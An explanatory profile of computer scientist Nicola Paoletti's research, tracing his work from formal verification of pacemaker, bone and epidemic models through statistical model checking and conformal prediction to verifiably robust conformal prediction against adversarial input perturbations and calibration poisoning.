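# Nicola Paoletti: from formal methods in Camerino to AI safety at King's College London

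## Who is Nicola Paoletti, and what did he learn to verify at Camerino and Oxford?

Nicola Paoletti is a Senior Lecturer in Computer Science at King's College London and deputy head of its Software Systems group. He works on mathematical guarantees for systems whose failure can hurt people. For much of his career these were medical devices such as pacemakers and insulin pumps; more recently they have included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to his King's staff page, he spent three months as an intern at Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2013 and took his doctorate at the University of Camerino, in central Italy, in 2014. He then did postdoctoral work at Oxford (2014–2016) and at Stony Brook University in New York State (2016–2018), and was a lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London (2018–2022), before joining King's.

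Much of Paoletti's later work relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's single prediction into a set containing the true answer with a chosen probability. His work at Camerino and Oxford was in an older discipline, formal verification, and the later work is hard to follow without it.

### Verifying a pacemaker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated requirement, or finding a case where it does not. A basic pacemaker, for example, has a timer that resets whenever the device senses a natural beat in the lower chambers of the heart. If the timer runs out first, the device sends an electrical pulse to make the heart beat. One sensible requirement is that consecutive beats are never more than, say, a second apart. Testing the device on recorded heart rhythms can reveal a fault, but passing shows only that it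 meets the requirement for those rhythms. A proof requires describing the pacemaker as a set of states (waiting for a beat, pacing, ignoring the signal for a moment after a beat) with exact rules for moving between them, then showing that no sequence of moves leads to a gap of more than a second.

Model checking gives this job to an algorithm, which explores all behaviours of the model. If one of them breaks the requirement, the algorithm can usually produce it as a step-by-step counterexample. But the number of combined states multiplies with each added component, so even a model with a short description can have too many states for a computer to explore. Researchers call this state explosion.

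A pacemaker also has to be checked together with the heart, because what it senses next depends on what it has just done to the heart. *Model Based Closed-Loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers*, by another research group, attributes over 40% of recalls of implantable devices to the growing complexity of their software, and argues that tests designed without regard to the state of the heart are ineffective. Chen and colleagues (2014) discuss pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, a fault that occurs only when pacemaker and heart interact, in which the device drives the heart rate up to unsafe levels.

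So verification must cover the device and the organ together. Engineers call such a pair a cyber-physical system. On his lab page, *Nicola Paoletti*, Paoletti defines these as systems "characterised by computing devices that monitor and control physical processes", and says he aims to design ones that are "provably correct". The usual mathematical model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with discrete jumps between modes. It can describe both the smooth rise and fall of voltage in the heart muscle and the pacemaker's instant switch from waiting to pacing.

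### Camerino: bones and airport vehicles

Paoletti worked on bone before he worked on the heart. A healthy skeleton constantly renews itself. Cells called osteoclasts dissolve old bone, osteoblasts lay down new bone, and osteocytes sense mechanical stress and signal for the work to begin. If the first two fall out of balance, the bone thins. The dblp bibliography lists his papers on this process from 2011 and 2012, nearly all written with Emanuela Merelli, a computer scientist at Camerino, and Pietro Liò. Marco Viceconti co-wrote several of them. In *Multiple verification in computational modeling of bone pathologies* (2011), Liò, Merelli and Paoletti thank Viceconti for discussions at the Rizzoli orthopaedic institutes in Bologna.

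In *Modelling osteomyelitis*, the most clinical of these papers, Liò, Paoletti, Moni and colleagues (2012) modelled an infection of the bone. They began with differential equations, which track cell populations and bone density as smoothly changing quantities, then built a stochastic version in which cells come in whole numbers and events happen at random. They added randomness because small fluctuations in two signalling molecules, RANKL and OPG, can change how many cells arrive at a site and when, which may alter the whole course of remodelling. They analysed the stochastic version with probabilistic model checking, which returns a number where ordinary model checking returns yes or no. This gave three estimators for clinical use: the expected bone density, the rate at which it changes, and its variance. The variance required the stochastic version because the differential equations contain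 no randomness.

Bone remodelling involves at least two levels, since stress on the tissue affects how cells behave. Paoletti's other line of work at Camerino studies levels in the abstract. In *Adaptability Checking in Multi-Level Complex Systems*, Merelli, Paoletti and Tesei (2014) describe a system using two state machines. The lower one, the behavioural level, contains every move the system can make. The upper one, the structural level, has a few states, each representing a mode of operation with a constraint that the lower level must satisfy while the mode lasts. The system stays in its mode until no next move satisfies the constraint, and then it begins to adapt. While adapting, it may break the old constraint and has to meet only a minimum condition for the transition, until it reaches a state that satisfies the constraint of a new mode.

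Does it always get there? Merelli and colleagues call a system strongly adaptable if every adaptation, whatever path it takes, ends in a permitted mode, and weakly adaptable if there is at least one way to keep going from mode to mode. They prove that the strong property holds exactly when the combined machine satisfies this formula:

AG((adapting ⇒ AF steady) ∧ progress)

A stands for "on all paths", G for "always" and F for "eventually". The formula means that at every point on every path the system can make a further move, and if it is adapting, every continuation eventually leads to a steady mode. The weak version replaces A with E ("on some path"). Both formulas belong to a standard logic, so existing model checkers can check them in time proportional to the number of states and transitions of the combined machine. That number may be enormous, because any state explosion already occurs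 in the behavioural level.

The paper's main example is a driverless vehicle that carries passengers around an airport. It can take the main road, which may be congested, or a secondary road, at any of three speeds. When the structural level includes a fallback mode, which keeps the vehicle on the secondary road and below top speed, every adaptation to congestion succeeds. Without the fallback mode, the vehicle can only try to return to normal driving, and it is weakly adaptable, meaning that it can succeed but may also keep adapting forever.

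A second example returns to bone, with three counters for up to two osteoclasts, four osteoblasts and two active osteocytes. The normal cycle of initiation, resorption and formation is strongly adaptable. Adding a micro-fracture triggers stronger signalling and requires a phase of high formation with at least three osteoblasts. Some paths now fail, and a reader can trace one by hand. Two osteoclasts are active and one osteoblast arrives, then both osteoclasts die off. Because the rules admit new osteoblasts only in proportion to the osteoclasts present, the count stays at one and the repair stalls. The biology is much simplified (a real remodelling site may have 50 osteoblasts and thousands of osteocytes), but model checking finds the exact sequence of events that leads to the failure, which a handful of simulations might not.

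Paoletti also published with other groups. His 2013 internship was in Microsoft's Biological Computation group, and in 2014 he was first author of *Analyzing and Synthesizing Genomic Logic Functions*, written with Boyan Yordanov, Youssef Hamadi, Christoph Wintersteiger and Hillel Kugler and published at CAV, a leading conference on verification. A genomic logic function is a rule for when a gene switches on, for instance "if regulator A is present and regulator B is absent". Analysing such a rule means checking it against requirements. Synthesis, which became his main subject at Oxford, starts from the requirements and uses an algorithm to search for rules that meet them.

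### Oxford: which parameters make a model safe?

At Oxford he joined the group of Marta Kwiatkowska, who works on the verification of probabilistic systems. Model checking normally requires every number in the model to be known. In biology many are not, since the speed of a chemical reaction may be a rough estimate or still open for a designer to choose. Parameter synthesis means computing which parameter values make a model satisfy a requirement. Češka, Dannenberg, Kwiatkowska and Paoletti introduced a method for this in *Precise Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (2014). A longer version, published under the same title in 2017, added a fuller treatment of the bounds and a third case study.

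Their smallest example has a single kind of molecule, X. New molecules appear at an unknown rate k₁, between 0.1 and 0.3, and each existing molecule disappears at rate 0.01. The count starts at 15 and can't exceed 40, so the model has 41 states, one for each possible count. The task is to find the values of k₁ for which the count has a probability of at least 0.4 of being between 15 and 20 at time 1,000.

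A rough calculation says what to expect. Production and loss balance when k₁ equals 0.01 times the count, so the population settles around 10 molecules for the lowest rate and around 30 for the highest. Values in between should work. The obvious way to find them is to try many values of k₁ and compute the probability for each, but this leaves the gaps between the trial values unexamined. The algorithm deals with whole intervals:

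1. Take the full interval from 0.1 to 0.3 and compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability, valid for every k₁ inside it.
2. If the lower bound is at least 0.4, the whole interval is safe. If the upper bound is below 0.4, the whole interval fails.
3. If neither is the case, split the interval and repeat with each piece.
4. Stop when the undecided pieces make up less than a chosen share of the original interval, in this example 5%.

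Everything rests on the bounds in the first step. The method replaces continuous time by a long series of random steps. At each step, the probability of being in a state s changes by what flows in from other states less what flows out:

τᵢ(s) = τᵢ₋₁(s) + (1/q) · (inflow − outflow)

where q is a constant at least as large as the fastest rate at which the system leaves any state. For an upper bound, the algorithm takes the value of k₁ that makes the bracket largest; for a lower bound, the value that makes it smallest. It need not search for these. The bracket is linear in each parameter, and such a function reaches its extremes at the corners of a box, or, with one parameter, at the two ends of the interval. The bounds are safe but loose, because the calculation picks the worst k₁ afresh for every state at every step, whereas a real system has one k₁ throughout. Češka and colleagues show that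 the error shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. This is why splitting works.

They built the method on PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that the 2011 bone paper had already cited, and tried it on an epidemic among 100 people, five of them infected at the start. They looked for the infection and recovery rates that give at least a 10% chance that the outbreak lasts 100 time units and dies out before 120. This took 42 seconds and 23 pieces with the recovery rate fixed, and 29 minutes and 1,320 pieces with both rates free. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however much the bounds are refined.

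The synthesis algorithm is computationally demanding, but its answer covers every parameter value in the range. Earlier researchers had estimated the same probability statistically and, in a similar experiment, put its peak at an infection rate of 0.25. The peak found with the synthesis algorithm lies between 0.267 and 0.3. Another case study examined a DNA walker, a molecular motor that steps along a track and should turn the right way at a junction. Over the whole assumed range of stepping rates, the walker has at least a 79% chance of having reached the correct end after 200 minutes and at most a 16% chance of having reached the wrong one. After 15 minutes, those bounds are under 2% and nearly 6%, which are too loose to show that the walker is more likely to have reached the correct end.

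### A pacemaker in a loop with a heart

Kwiatkowska's group also worked on pacemakers, and dblp lists seven papers on heart models or pacemakers that she and Paoletti wrote together between 2014 and 2018. The fullest is *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers* (Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska, 2017), whose journal version dates from September 2018, after Paoletti had left Oxford. Some patients' hearts fail to speed up when they climb stairs or get upset, and a rate-adaptive pacemaker does this for them. Tuning one properly requires exercise tests that many cardiac patients cannot tolerate, so the three researchers wanted to do more of the tuning on a computer.

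Their pacemaker has two sensors. An accelerometer notices movement at once but judges effort badly. The other sensor measures the QT interval, the time the lower chambers take to discharge and recharge in each beat, which shortens under physical or mental stress; it is accurate but slow. An algorithm blends the two:

- If neither sensor indicates activity, the device paces at the resting rate.
- If both do, it follows the QT sensor.
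- If only the QT sensor does, the cause may be mental stress, and the device follows it up to a cap of about 90 beats a minute.
- If only the accelerometer does, exercise may have just begun or the signal may be false, so the device follows the accelerometer with a weight that falls from 0.8 to zero over a minute.

The heart model has ten conduction nodes, which pass the electrical signal between the upper and lower chambers with random delays. The researchers estimated those delays from electrocardiograms. One recording came from a volunteer among the researchers, one from a public database, and one from Alan Dix, who wore sensors while walking more than 1,000 miles around Wales. A fourth model pooled data from ten patients' exercise tests.

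In the closed loop, the simulated heart generates its own QT intervals, so the heart and the pacemaker affect each other. Paoletti and his colleagues tested the effect of this feedback by switching off the cross-checks between the sensors and simulating an accelerometer that wrongly reported activity for 30 seconds in a patient at rest. The device paced faster, which shortened the QT interval. The QT sensor registered the shorter interval as exercise and raised the rate again. Across the three individual models, this runaway was between 18% and 59% more likely in the closed loop than in an open-loop version fed with prerecorded QT intervals, so testing the pacemaker against recordings would have underestimated the danger. The runaway stopped when the full blending algorithm was restored.

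Other experiments tested whether the device keeps up with exercise. In a simulated Bruce protocol, a common stress test with seven three-minute stages, the paced heart rate followed the ideal rate closely except when the QT sensor used a simple linear rule for the first subject. The gap in that case stayed under 20 beats a minute. As the block between the upper and lower chambers became more severe, the share of beats that came from the pacemaker rose and levelled off near 90%.

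These results are statistical estimates, whereas those for the bone and epidemic models were proofs. This was the most realistic of Paoletti's models, and no exact method exists for one this rich, so already at Oxford he and his colleagues turned to statistical model checking. They ran the simulation many times (100 runs for each exercise curve, 50,000 for each setting of the block) and estimated the answer from the runs, with a 99% confidence interval in the exercise tests.

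A result of this kind, whether exact or statistical, holds for the model and not for the patient. The heart model does not separate the left ventricle from the right. The first two subjects had no particular arrhythmia, and the researchers added the block and the irregular rhythm by changing parameters. The pacemaker is also a model, based on a simplified version of a published design rather than the code of a commercial device. More simulations would narrow the confidence intervals, but those intervals measure only the chance variation between runs. If the model represents a patient's heart inaccurately, even a very narrow interval can miss the true value for that patient.

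## How did he move from exact proofs to statistical guarantees at Stony Brook and Royal Holloway?

In 2016 Paoletti joined Scott Smolka's group at Stony Brook and worked on CyberCardia, a project to model, verify and validate implantable heart devices. Its 2016 overview paper has 18 authors, including Edmund Clarke, who shared the Turing Award for developing model checking, and researchers who study the heart's electrical activity. The project's website also lists papers by Paoletti on insulin control, flocking and neural networks. In *Synthesizing Stealthy Reprogramming Attacks on Cardiac Devices* (2018), he and seven co-authors showed in computer experiments that malicious reprogramming can stop an implantable defibrillator from treating dangerous heart rhythms and still be hard to detect.

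### An artificial pancreas without meal announcements

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines an insulin pump with a glucose sensor and an algorithm that sets the dose. The first commercial one required patients to enter the time and carbohydrate content of each meal, and a mistake could lead to a harmful dose. In *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017), Paoletti, Liu and colleagues designed a controller that needs no such input.

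The controller uses a model of how glucose and insulin move through the body. It estimates the patient's current state and any recent meal or exercise from sensor readings, which are noisy and lag behind blood glucose. It then computes the doses with the best worst-case outcome over the next 150 minutes, across the meals and activities that are plausible at that time of day. Glucose below the target counts twice as heavily as glucose above it, because low glucose is more dangerous.

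The set of plausible meals comes from past records, so no proof can show that it contains everything a patient might do. Instead, the method for building the set guarantees, with a chosen probability, that a plan that works for everything in the set also works for the patient's actual behaviour. This guarantee applies to requirements of a suitable mathematical form.

The team tested the controller only on simulated patients, and it kept glucose in the safe range (3.9 to 11.1 mmol/L) between 84% and 100% of the time. One of the hardest tests had three meals and up to three snacks at irregular times, with unusually large amounts of carbohydrate. Across 50 runs of that test, glucose stayed in range 87.56% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a simpler controller that assumed the patient was neither eating nor exercising. Time above the range fell from 17.85% to 9.33%, but time below it doubled,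 from 1.55% to 3.11%. Paoletti and colleagues regard these lows as minor, since the average lowest value was 3.84 mmol/L. The comparison also somewhat favours their design, because the simpler controller stands in for commercial devices whose users announce their meals, and in these tests nobody announced them.

### A neural network that imitates a model checker

Each dose took 4 to 18 seconds to compute on an ordinary PC. That is fast enough for an insulin pump, whose sensor reports only every five minutes, but too slow for a quadcopter. Model checking is often even slower, and for most hybrid systems no algorithm can always decide exactly whether an unsafe state is reachable.

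Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, proposed doing the slow checking in advance. They checked thousands of example states, then trained a neural network to reproduce the answers. The title of a paper the group had posted in December 2017, *How to Learn a Model Checker*, sums up the idea.

Each training example is a state of the system, labelled by whether an unsafe state can be reached from it within a time limit. To produce the labels, the researchers used a solver called dReal to try to prove that no unsafe state is reachable and, if that failed, to try to prove that one is. They would have labelled a state dangerous if both attempts had failed, but this never happened. In systems without randomness or choice, each state has only one future, so they could use a simulator instead. Dangerous states are sometimes rare, so the researchers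 also ran the model backwards from unsafe states to give the network more examples of states that lead to them.

They tried the method on six systems, including a quadcopter, a cruise controller and a helicopter. The best network for each classified between 99.25% and 99.98% of fresh test states correctly, in about a millisecond per state. For four of the systems, 20,000 training examples were enough, but the helicopter and a car powertrain needed a million.

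Among the remaining errors, missed dangers are more serious than false alarms. A false alarm may trigger an unnecessary precaution, but if the network labels a dangerous state safe, nothing intervenes and the system may fail. Such misses made up at most 0.33% of all test states, including the safe ones, so where danger is rare the network may miss a much larger fraction of the dangerous states.

Phan and colleagues reduced the misses by lowering the threshold above which the network's output counts as "dangerous". For a model of a spiking neuron, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.06 eliminated every miss on the test set and reduced accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. They also searched for misses with an optimisation algorithm and retrained the network on the ones they found. For the powertrain, 150 rounds of this cut misses from 0.33% to 0.15% but raised false alarms from 0.48% to 2.89%.

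For four of the systems, a statistical test also confirmed that one type of network had a true accuracy of at least 99.7% and a miss rate of at most 0.2%, with a 1% chance of error in the test. But these figures describe the network's performance over all states, and flying a quadcopter safely requires knowing whether the network's answer about the present state is wrong.

### Conformal prediction

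Paoletti moved to Royal Holloway in 2018, and from 2019 he and his colleagues approached this problem with conformal prediction. Vladimir Vovk, who is also at Royal Holloway, set out the method in a 2005 book with Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. In *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* (2025), the slides of a talk at Oxford on 6 November 2025, Paoletti explains it in steps:

1. Choose a score S(x, y) that measures how badly an answer y fits the model's prediction for an input x. If the model predicts a number f(x), a common choice is the size of the error, |f(x) − y|.
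2. Take a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples kept out of training, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the matching quantile of the scores. This threshold, q, is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, form a prediction set from every answer whose score is at most q:

C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ q}

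The set then contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This probability is the method's coverage.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's glucose an hour ahead, and there are 19 calibration examples. For an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If that error is 1.2 mmol/L and the model now predicts 6.0, the prediction set runs from 4.8 to 7.2.

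The new example brings the number of errors to 20. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks by size. In 18 of those ranks it is no larger than the threshold, so the probability that it falls within the threshold is 90%.

This argument holds however the model works and however good it is. A poor model makes large errors, so its prediction sets are wide. Having too few calibration examples also widens the sets. With eight or fewer and a 10% error rate, k is larger than n, so there is no finite threshold and the set must include every possible answer.

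Paoletti contrasts conformal prediction with Bayesian neural networks, which use probability distributions instead of fixed weights. Their correctness depends on assumptions chosen before training, and their guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data. Conformal prediction works with any amount of data and assumes only that the data are exchangeable.

### Rejecting unreliable predictions

Between 2019 and 2021, Paoletti combined conformal prediction with neural state classification in papers with Smolka, Scott Stoller of Stony Brook, and Luca Bortolussi and Francesca Cairoli of the University of Trieste. They called the result neural predictive monitoring. It predicts, while a system runs, whether the system will soon violate a requirement.

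A prediction set can show which of the network's predictions may be unreliable. The network gives each state a likelihood of being safe and of being dangerous, and each label's score is one minus its likelihood. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. If the likelihoods are 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "dangerous", the scores are 0.03 and 0.97, and only "safe" enters the set. If the likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.45, both labels enter, so the monitor can't rule out danger. With a threshold of 0.3, neither label would enter in the second case. An empty set is also a warning, because it means the network's confidence is lower for this state than for nearly all the calibration examples.

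*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) describes how the earlier monitors used uncertainty measures of this kind to determine whether a prediction was reliable. A timely warning lets a device switch to a fail-safe mode. A 2021 version also worked when the monitor had only noisy, incomplete observations of the system. Paoletti describes the overall change as trading "hard" model-checking guarantees for probabilistic ones.

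### How safe, not just whether

These monitors answered only yes or no, and only about reaching an unsafe state. The 2022 paper extends them to signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals over time. For instance, the formula

G[0,60] (glucose ≥ 3.9)

means that glucose stays at or above 3.9 throughout the next 60 minutes. STL also measures by how much a signal meets or misses a requirement, a quantity called robustness. Here it is the smallest margin during the hour. If glucose falls no lower than 4.4, the robustness is +0.5; if it falls to 3.6, the robustness is −0.3. For a requirement that something happen at least once, STL takes the largest margin instead.

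When a system behaves randomly, one state can lead to many futures, each with its own robustness value. Cairoli and colleagues trained a network to predict a range for these values, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calibration score is how far a true value falls outside the predicted range, and is negative if the value lies inside. The threshold then widens or narrows the range at both ends. A state counts as safe if its range is entirely above zero, unsafe if the range is entirely below zero, and risky if the range contains zero.

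They tested the method on simulations of automated anaesthesia, a heated tank, buildings with up to eight heated rooms and networks of up to six genes. The monitors rarely misclassified more than 4% of states. For one room of a two-room building, calibration raised coverage from 89.25% to 90.19%, against a target of 90%. For one anaesthesia requirement, coverage reached only 87.98%, even though the ranges were about 170% wider than the actual spread of values. The ranges were 34% wider on average across all the tests. A prediction takes microseconds, although generating the data and training the network took many hours for the largest systems.

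Paoletti also worked with Hongkai Chen, Shan Lin and Smolka, using STL to define resilience as recovering quickly from a violation and then avoiding another for as long as possible. Their paper won the best-paper award at FORMATS 2022, a conference on timed systems. Separately, he worked with Pallavi Bagga and Kostas Stathis on automated negotiation, using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to develop bargaining strategies for software agents.

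### When the future branches

A single range is of little use when a system can go in several different directions. For example, a car at a junction may go straight, turn left, or turn right into a one-way street. Going straight or left is safe and turning right is not, so one range for all three has to stretch from clearly unsafe to clearly safe. After moving to King's, Paoletti co-wrote *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to compute a separate range for each branch, or mode. A generative model produces possible trajectories, a classifier sorts them by mode, and the researchers calibrate each mode's range on examples of that mode.

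The table compares the width of a single range with the combined width of the separate ranges, for a target coverage of 90% in every mode.

| Simulated test | Single range | Separate ranges | Lowest coverage in any mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Junction: no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
| Junction: keep clear of another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
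| Junction: both rules, plus a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

In three tests the separate ranges were 43% to 53% narrower, and they showed which choice was dangerous. In the test with another car, every choice was safe, so there was less to gain from separating them, and the ranges were 18% wider. In the room with obstacles, two of the four routes were rare, and splitting the data left the method with too few examples to give them a finite range.

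### An average, and a condition

The main objection to using conformal prediction for safety is that 90% coverage is an average over inputs. If 5% of a system's states are dangerous, a monitor could label all of them safe and still be right 95% of the time, above a 90% target. Paoletti says in his slides that the standard guarantee is only an average, and he cites a proof that no method can remove this limit in general. When inputs vary continuously, guaranteeing coverage for every input requires assumptions about the distribution, unlimited data, or prediction sets too broad to be useful.

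One weaker improvement is to divide the examples into groups and calibrate each separately, as the 2025 paper does with modes. The same could be done for patients of different ages, or for safe and dangerous states, which would rule out the monitor that misses every danger. Another is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input, so that coverage holds for inputs near it. Both methods leave less data for setting each threshold, and rare groups, which may matter most, have the least.

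The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails when the conditions of use differ from those of calibration. Paoletti calls this "more frequent than not". Monitoring a running system breaks the assumption even without outside changes, because each state follows from the one before. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and tested their monitor on a sequence of 20 consecutive states. It tracked changes in robustness well, but its ranges were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide, and the theory no longer guaranteed their coverage.

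If only the mix of inputs has changed, there is a known correction. It weights each calibration example by how much more or less common such inputs are under the new conditions than under the old:

w(x) = new probability of x / old probability of x

This correction restores the guarantee if the ratio is known, but no ratio is available when a device meets conditions nobody anticipated. It also does not help when someone deliberately alters the inputs to cause an error, a problem Paoletti took up at King's.

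## What has he worked on at King's, and how can a guarantee survive an attack?

Paoletti moved to King's in 2022 and brought a research grant with him. That February, Royal Holloway's *Dr. Nicola Paoletti awarded EPSRC grant to study security of medical devices* (2022) announced that he had won a New Investigator Award from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, for a project named MCPS-VeriSec. King's College London's *Five King's scientists win prestigious New Investigator Awards* (2023) lists the same award and project, worth over £420,000 across three years. The grant number is probably EP/W014785. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges EPSRC award EP/W014785/2 without naming the project, and the final "2" would fit a grant that had moved between universities.

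MCPS stands for medical cyber-physical systems. The project continues the work on reprogramming attacks that he began at Stony Brook. Its partners include Stony Brook and a start-up, Diabetes Neuromathix. The project uses simulation to study hard-to-detect attacks on implanted heart devices and artificial pancreases. These attacks are tailored to one patient's condition and target weaknesses in a device's AI components. The eventual goal is better security certification. A European Union project, REXASI-PRO, paid for other work by the group.

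Mehran Hosseini was a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2023 to 2025 and then became a lecturer at the University of Manchester. The group's current members at King's include Milad Kazemi, a postdoctoral researcher, and the doctoral students Tom Kuipers, Hannah Lydon, Jessica Lally, Edoardo Pona, Viktoria Novikova and Basak Kocaoglu. Two master's students, Linus Jeary and Aman Bilkhoo, were first authors on papers about conformal prediction.

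### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is meant to make a model err. Changing the pixels of a photograph by amounts nobody would notice can make a neural network mislabel it, often with high confidence.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage because the error on a new example is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. An attacker destroys that symmetry by picking a change that makes the error on the true answer large. To be robust, a prediction set has to contain the true answer y with the chosen probability whatever the attacker does, up to some limit ε on the size of the change δ:

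P(y ∈ C(x + δ)) ≥ 1 − α, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

The first robust methods used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. A small attack can shift this average only slightly, so a somewhat higher threshold compensates for the shift. Gendler and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, but Yan and colleagues later found that the proof did not account for the error in estimating an average from a limited number of samples. Their corrected version, RSCP+, accounts for that error, but as a result its sets often contain every possible label.

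### Bounding the scores with a verifier

In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Jeary, Hosseini, Kuipers and Paoletti replaced the noise with formal verification. They presented the method, VRCP, at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and an extended version appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026.

VRCP relies on a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. In VRCP, this region contains every image within ε of a given one. The simplest verifiers start with the range of values each input can take and carry these ranges through the network layer by layer. Paoletti's parameter synthesis at Oxford similarly bounded a probability over a whole interval of reaction rates.

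One variant, robust inference, calibrates in the ordinary way and does the extra work on each new input. For every label, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score across all inputs within ε of the one received. The label enters the prediction set if this bound is no higher than the threshold. Paoletti gives an example in his Oxford slides with three classes, called A, B and C here, and a threshold of 0.75:

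| Class | Score of the input received | Lower bound within ε | In the plain set? | In the robust set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.23 | no | yes |
| B | 0.91 | 0.79 | no | no |
| C | 0.28 | 0.12 | yes | yes |

The network assigns C by far the highest probability, and plain conformal prediction returns C alone. But the verifier can't rule out an image within ε that gives A a score as low as 0.23. The input may be a picture of A that someone has altered to look like C, so A has to stay in the set. B's score is above the threshold throughout the region, so the method can still exclude it.

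The proof is short. Let x be the clean input and x̃ the attacked one. They are at most ε apart, so x is among the inputs that the verifier considers when it receives x̃. For the true label y, this gives

lower bound at x̃ ≤ S(x, y)

The clean input is exchangeable with the calibration data, so S(x, y) is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it is, the lower bound is too, so the set includes the true label. The argument depends only on the size of the attacker's change, not on how the attacker chose it. The bounds also needn't be exact, because a loose verifier produces lower bounds that are too low, which can add extra labels but never removes the true one.

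The other variant, robust calibration, does all the verification in advance. The verifier computes an upper bound on the true label's score around each calibration example, and these worst-case scores set the threshold. New inputs then need only an ordinary score. The ranking argument still works because the worst-case score around a new clean input is exchangeable with those around the calibration examples. An attack within ε can't push the new input's score above that worst case.

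Robust calibration therefore adds no running time once the system is in use, which matters for a device that must react quickly. Robust inference gave slightly smaller sets in the image tests and can use a different ε for each input, whereas robust calibration must be redone whenever ε changes.

Paoletti adds in the slides that robust calibration also withstands poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the calibration data. If the attacker moves a calibration input by at most ε, the region around the altered input still contains the original, so the upper bound is at least as high as the original score and the threshold can't be too low. This doesn't cover altered labels. If the attacker changes the new input as well, the region has to be large enough for both changes together.

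VRCP also works for regression, where the model predicts a range for a number, as in the STL monitors. Robust inference takes the lowest value the lower limit could have within ε and the highest value the upper limit could have, then applies the usual conformal correction at both ends. According to Jeary and colleagues, earlier robust methods handled only classification and only the ℓ2 norm.

### What the tests found

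The main tests used three standard collections of small images. An attacker with full knowledge of the network altered each test image in 100 small steps, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.03 for CIFAR10 and 0.02 for the others. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the coverage under attack and the average number of labels in a set.

| Method | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
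|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 87.8%, 1.7 labels | 89.0%, 6.7 labels | 88.6%, 38.2 labels |
| RSCP+ | 100%, 10 labels | 100%, 100 labels | 100%, 200 labels |
| RSCP+ with a learned adjustment | 98.3%, 8.4 labels | 92.5%, 26.4 labels | 93.1%, 90.6 labels |
| VRCP, robust inference | 98.6%, 4.5 labels | 97.1%, 22.5 labels | 95.8%, 72.5 labels |
| VRCP, robust calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 labels | 98.3%, 23.7 labels | 96.5%, 77.8 labels |

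RSCP+ always included the correct label, but only by returning every label, which gives the user no information. The learned adjustment needs 500 extra examples, and its results varied greatly depending on which examples it received. VRCP's set sizes barely changed across 50 random splits of the data.

The comparison depends partly on computing effort. Jeary and colleagues gave the smoothing methods 1,024 noisy samples per image, four times as many as earlier researchers had used. But *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), which presents a rival method, says that early smoothing methods needed about 10,000 samples to produce acceptably small sets, and that a newer smoothing method needs about 200.

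On CIFAR10, plain conformal prediction lost only 2.2 percentage points and VRCP's sets were nearly three times as large, but the attack was very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack's step size of 1/255 suggests, changing one colour value of one pixel by about 8 of its 255 levels would use up the whole limit of 0.03. The measured loss is also only what one attack achieved, whereas VRCP's guarantee holds for every attack within the limit.

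The failure was larger in the regression tests, where the task was to predict the total reward that software agents would collect over five steps of a simple simulated game, given their starting positions. In one game, two agents try to reach a landmark while avoiding an adversary. As the ℓ∞ limit on the attack rose from 0.01 to 0.04, plain coverage in this game fell from 87.1% to 74.5%. At 0.04, robust inference covered 98.5% of the outcomes with intervals 74% wider than the plain ones, and robust calibration covered 96.6% with intervals 64% wider.

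### What the protection costs

VRCP covers more than its target because its prediction sets allow for the worst change to every input, and few real attacks find the worst change every time. Loose bounds from the verifier raise coverage further. As a result, the sets are larger, even when nobody is attacking.

They also have to choose ε beforehand. The guarantee doesn't hold for attacks larger than ε, but a larger ε makes the sets less informative. A norm also doesn't describe every kind of tampering. Rotating a photograph slightly leaves it recognisable but changes many pixels by large amounts, so the change can far exceed any ε that VRCP could usefully handle.

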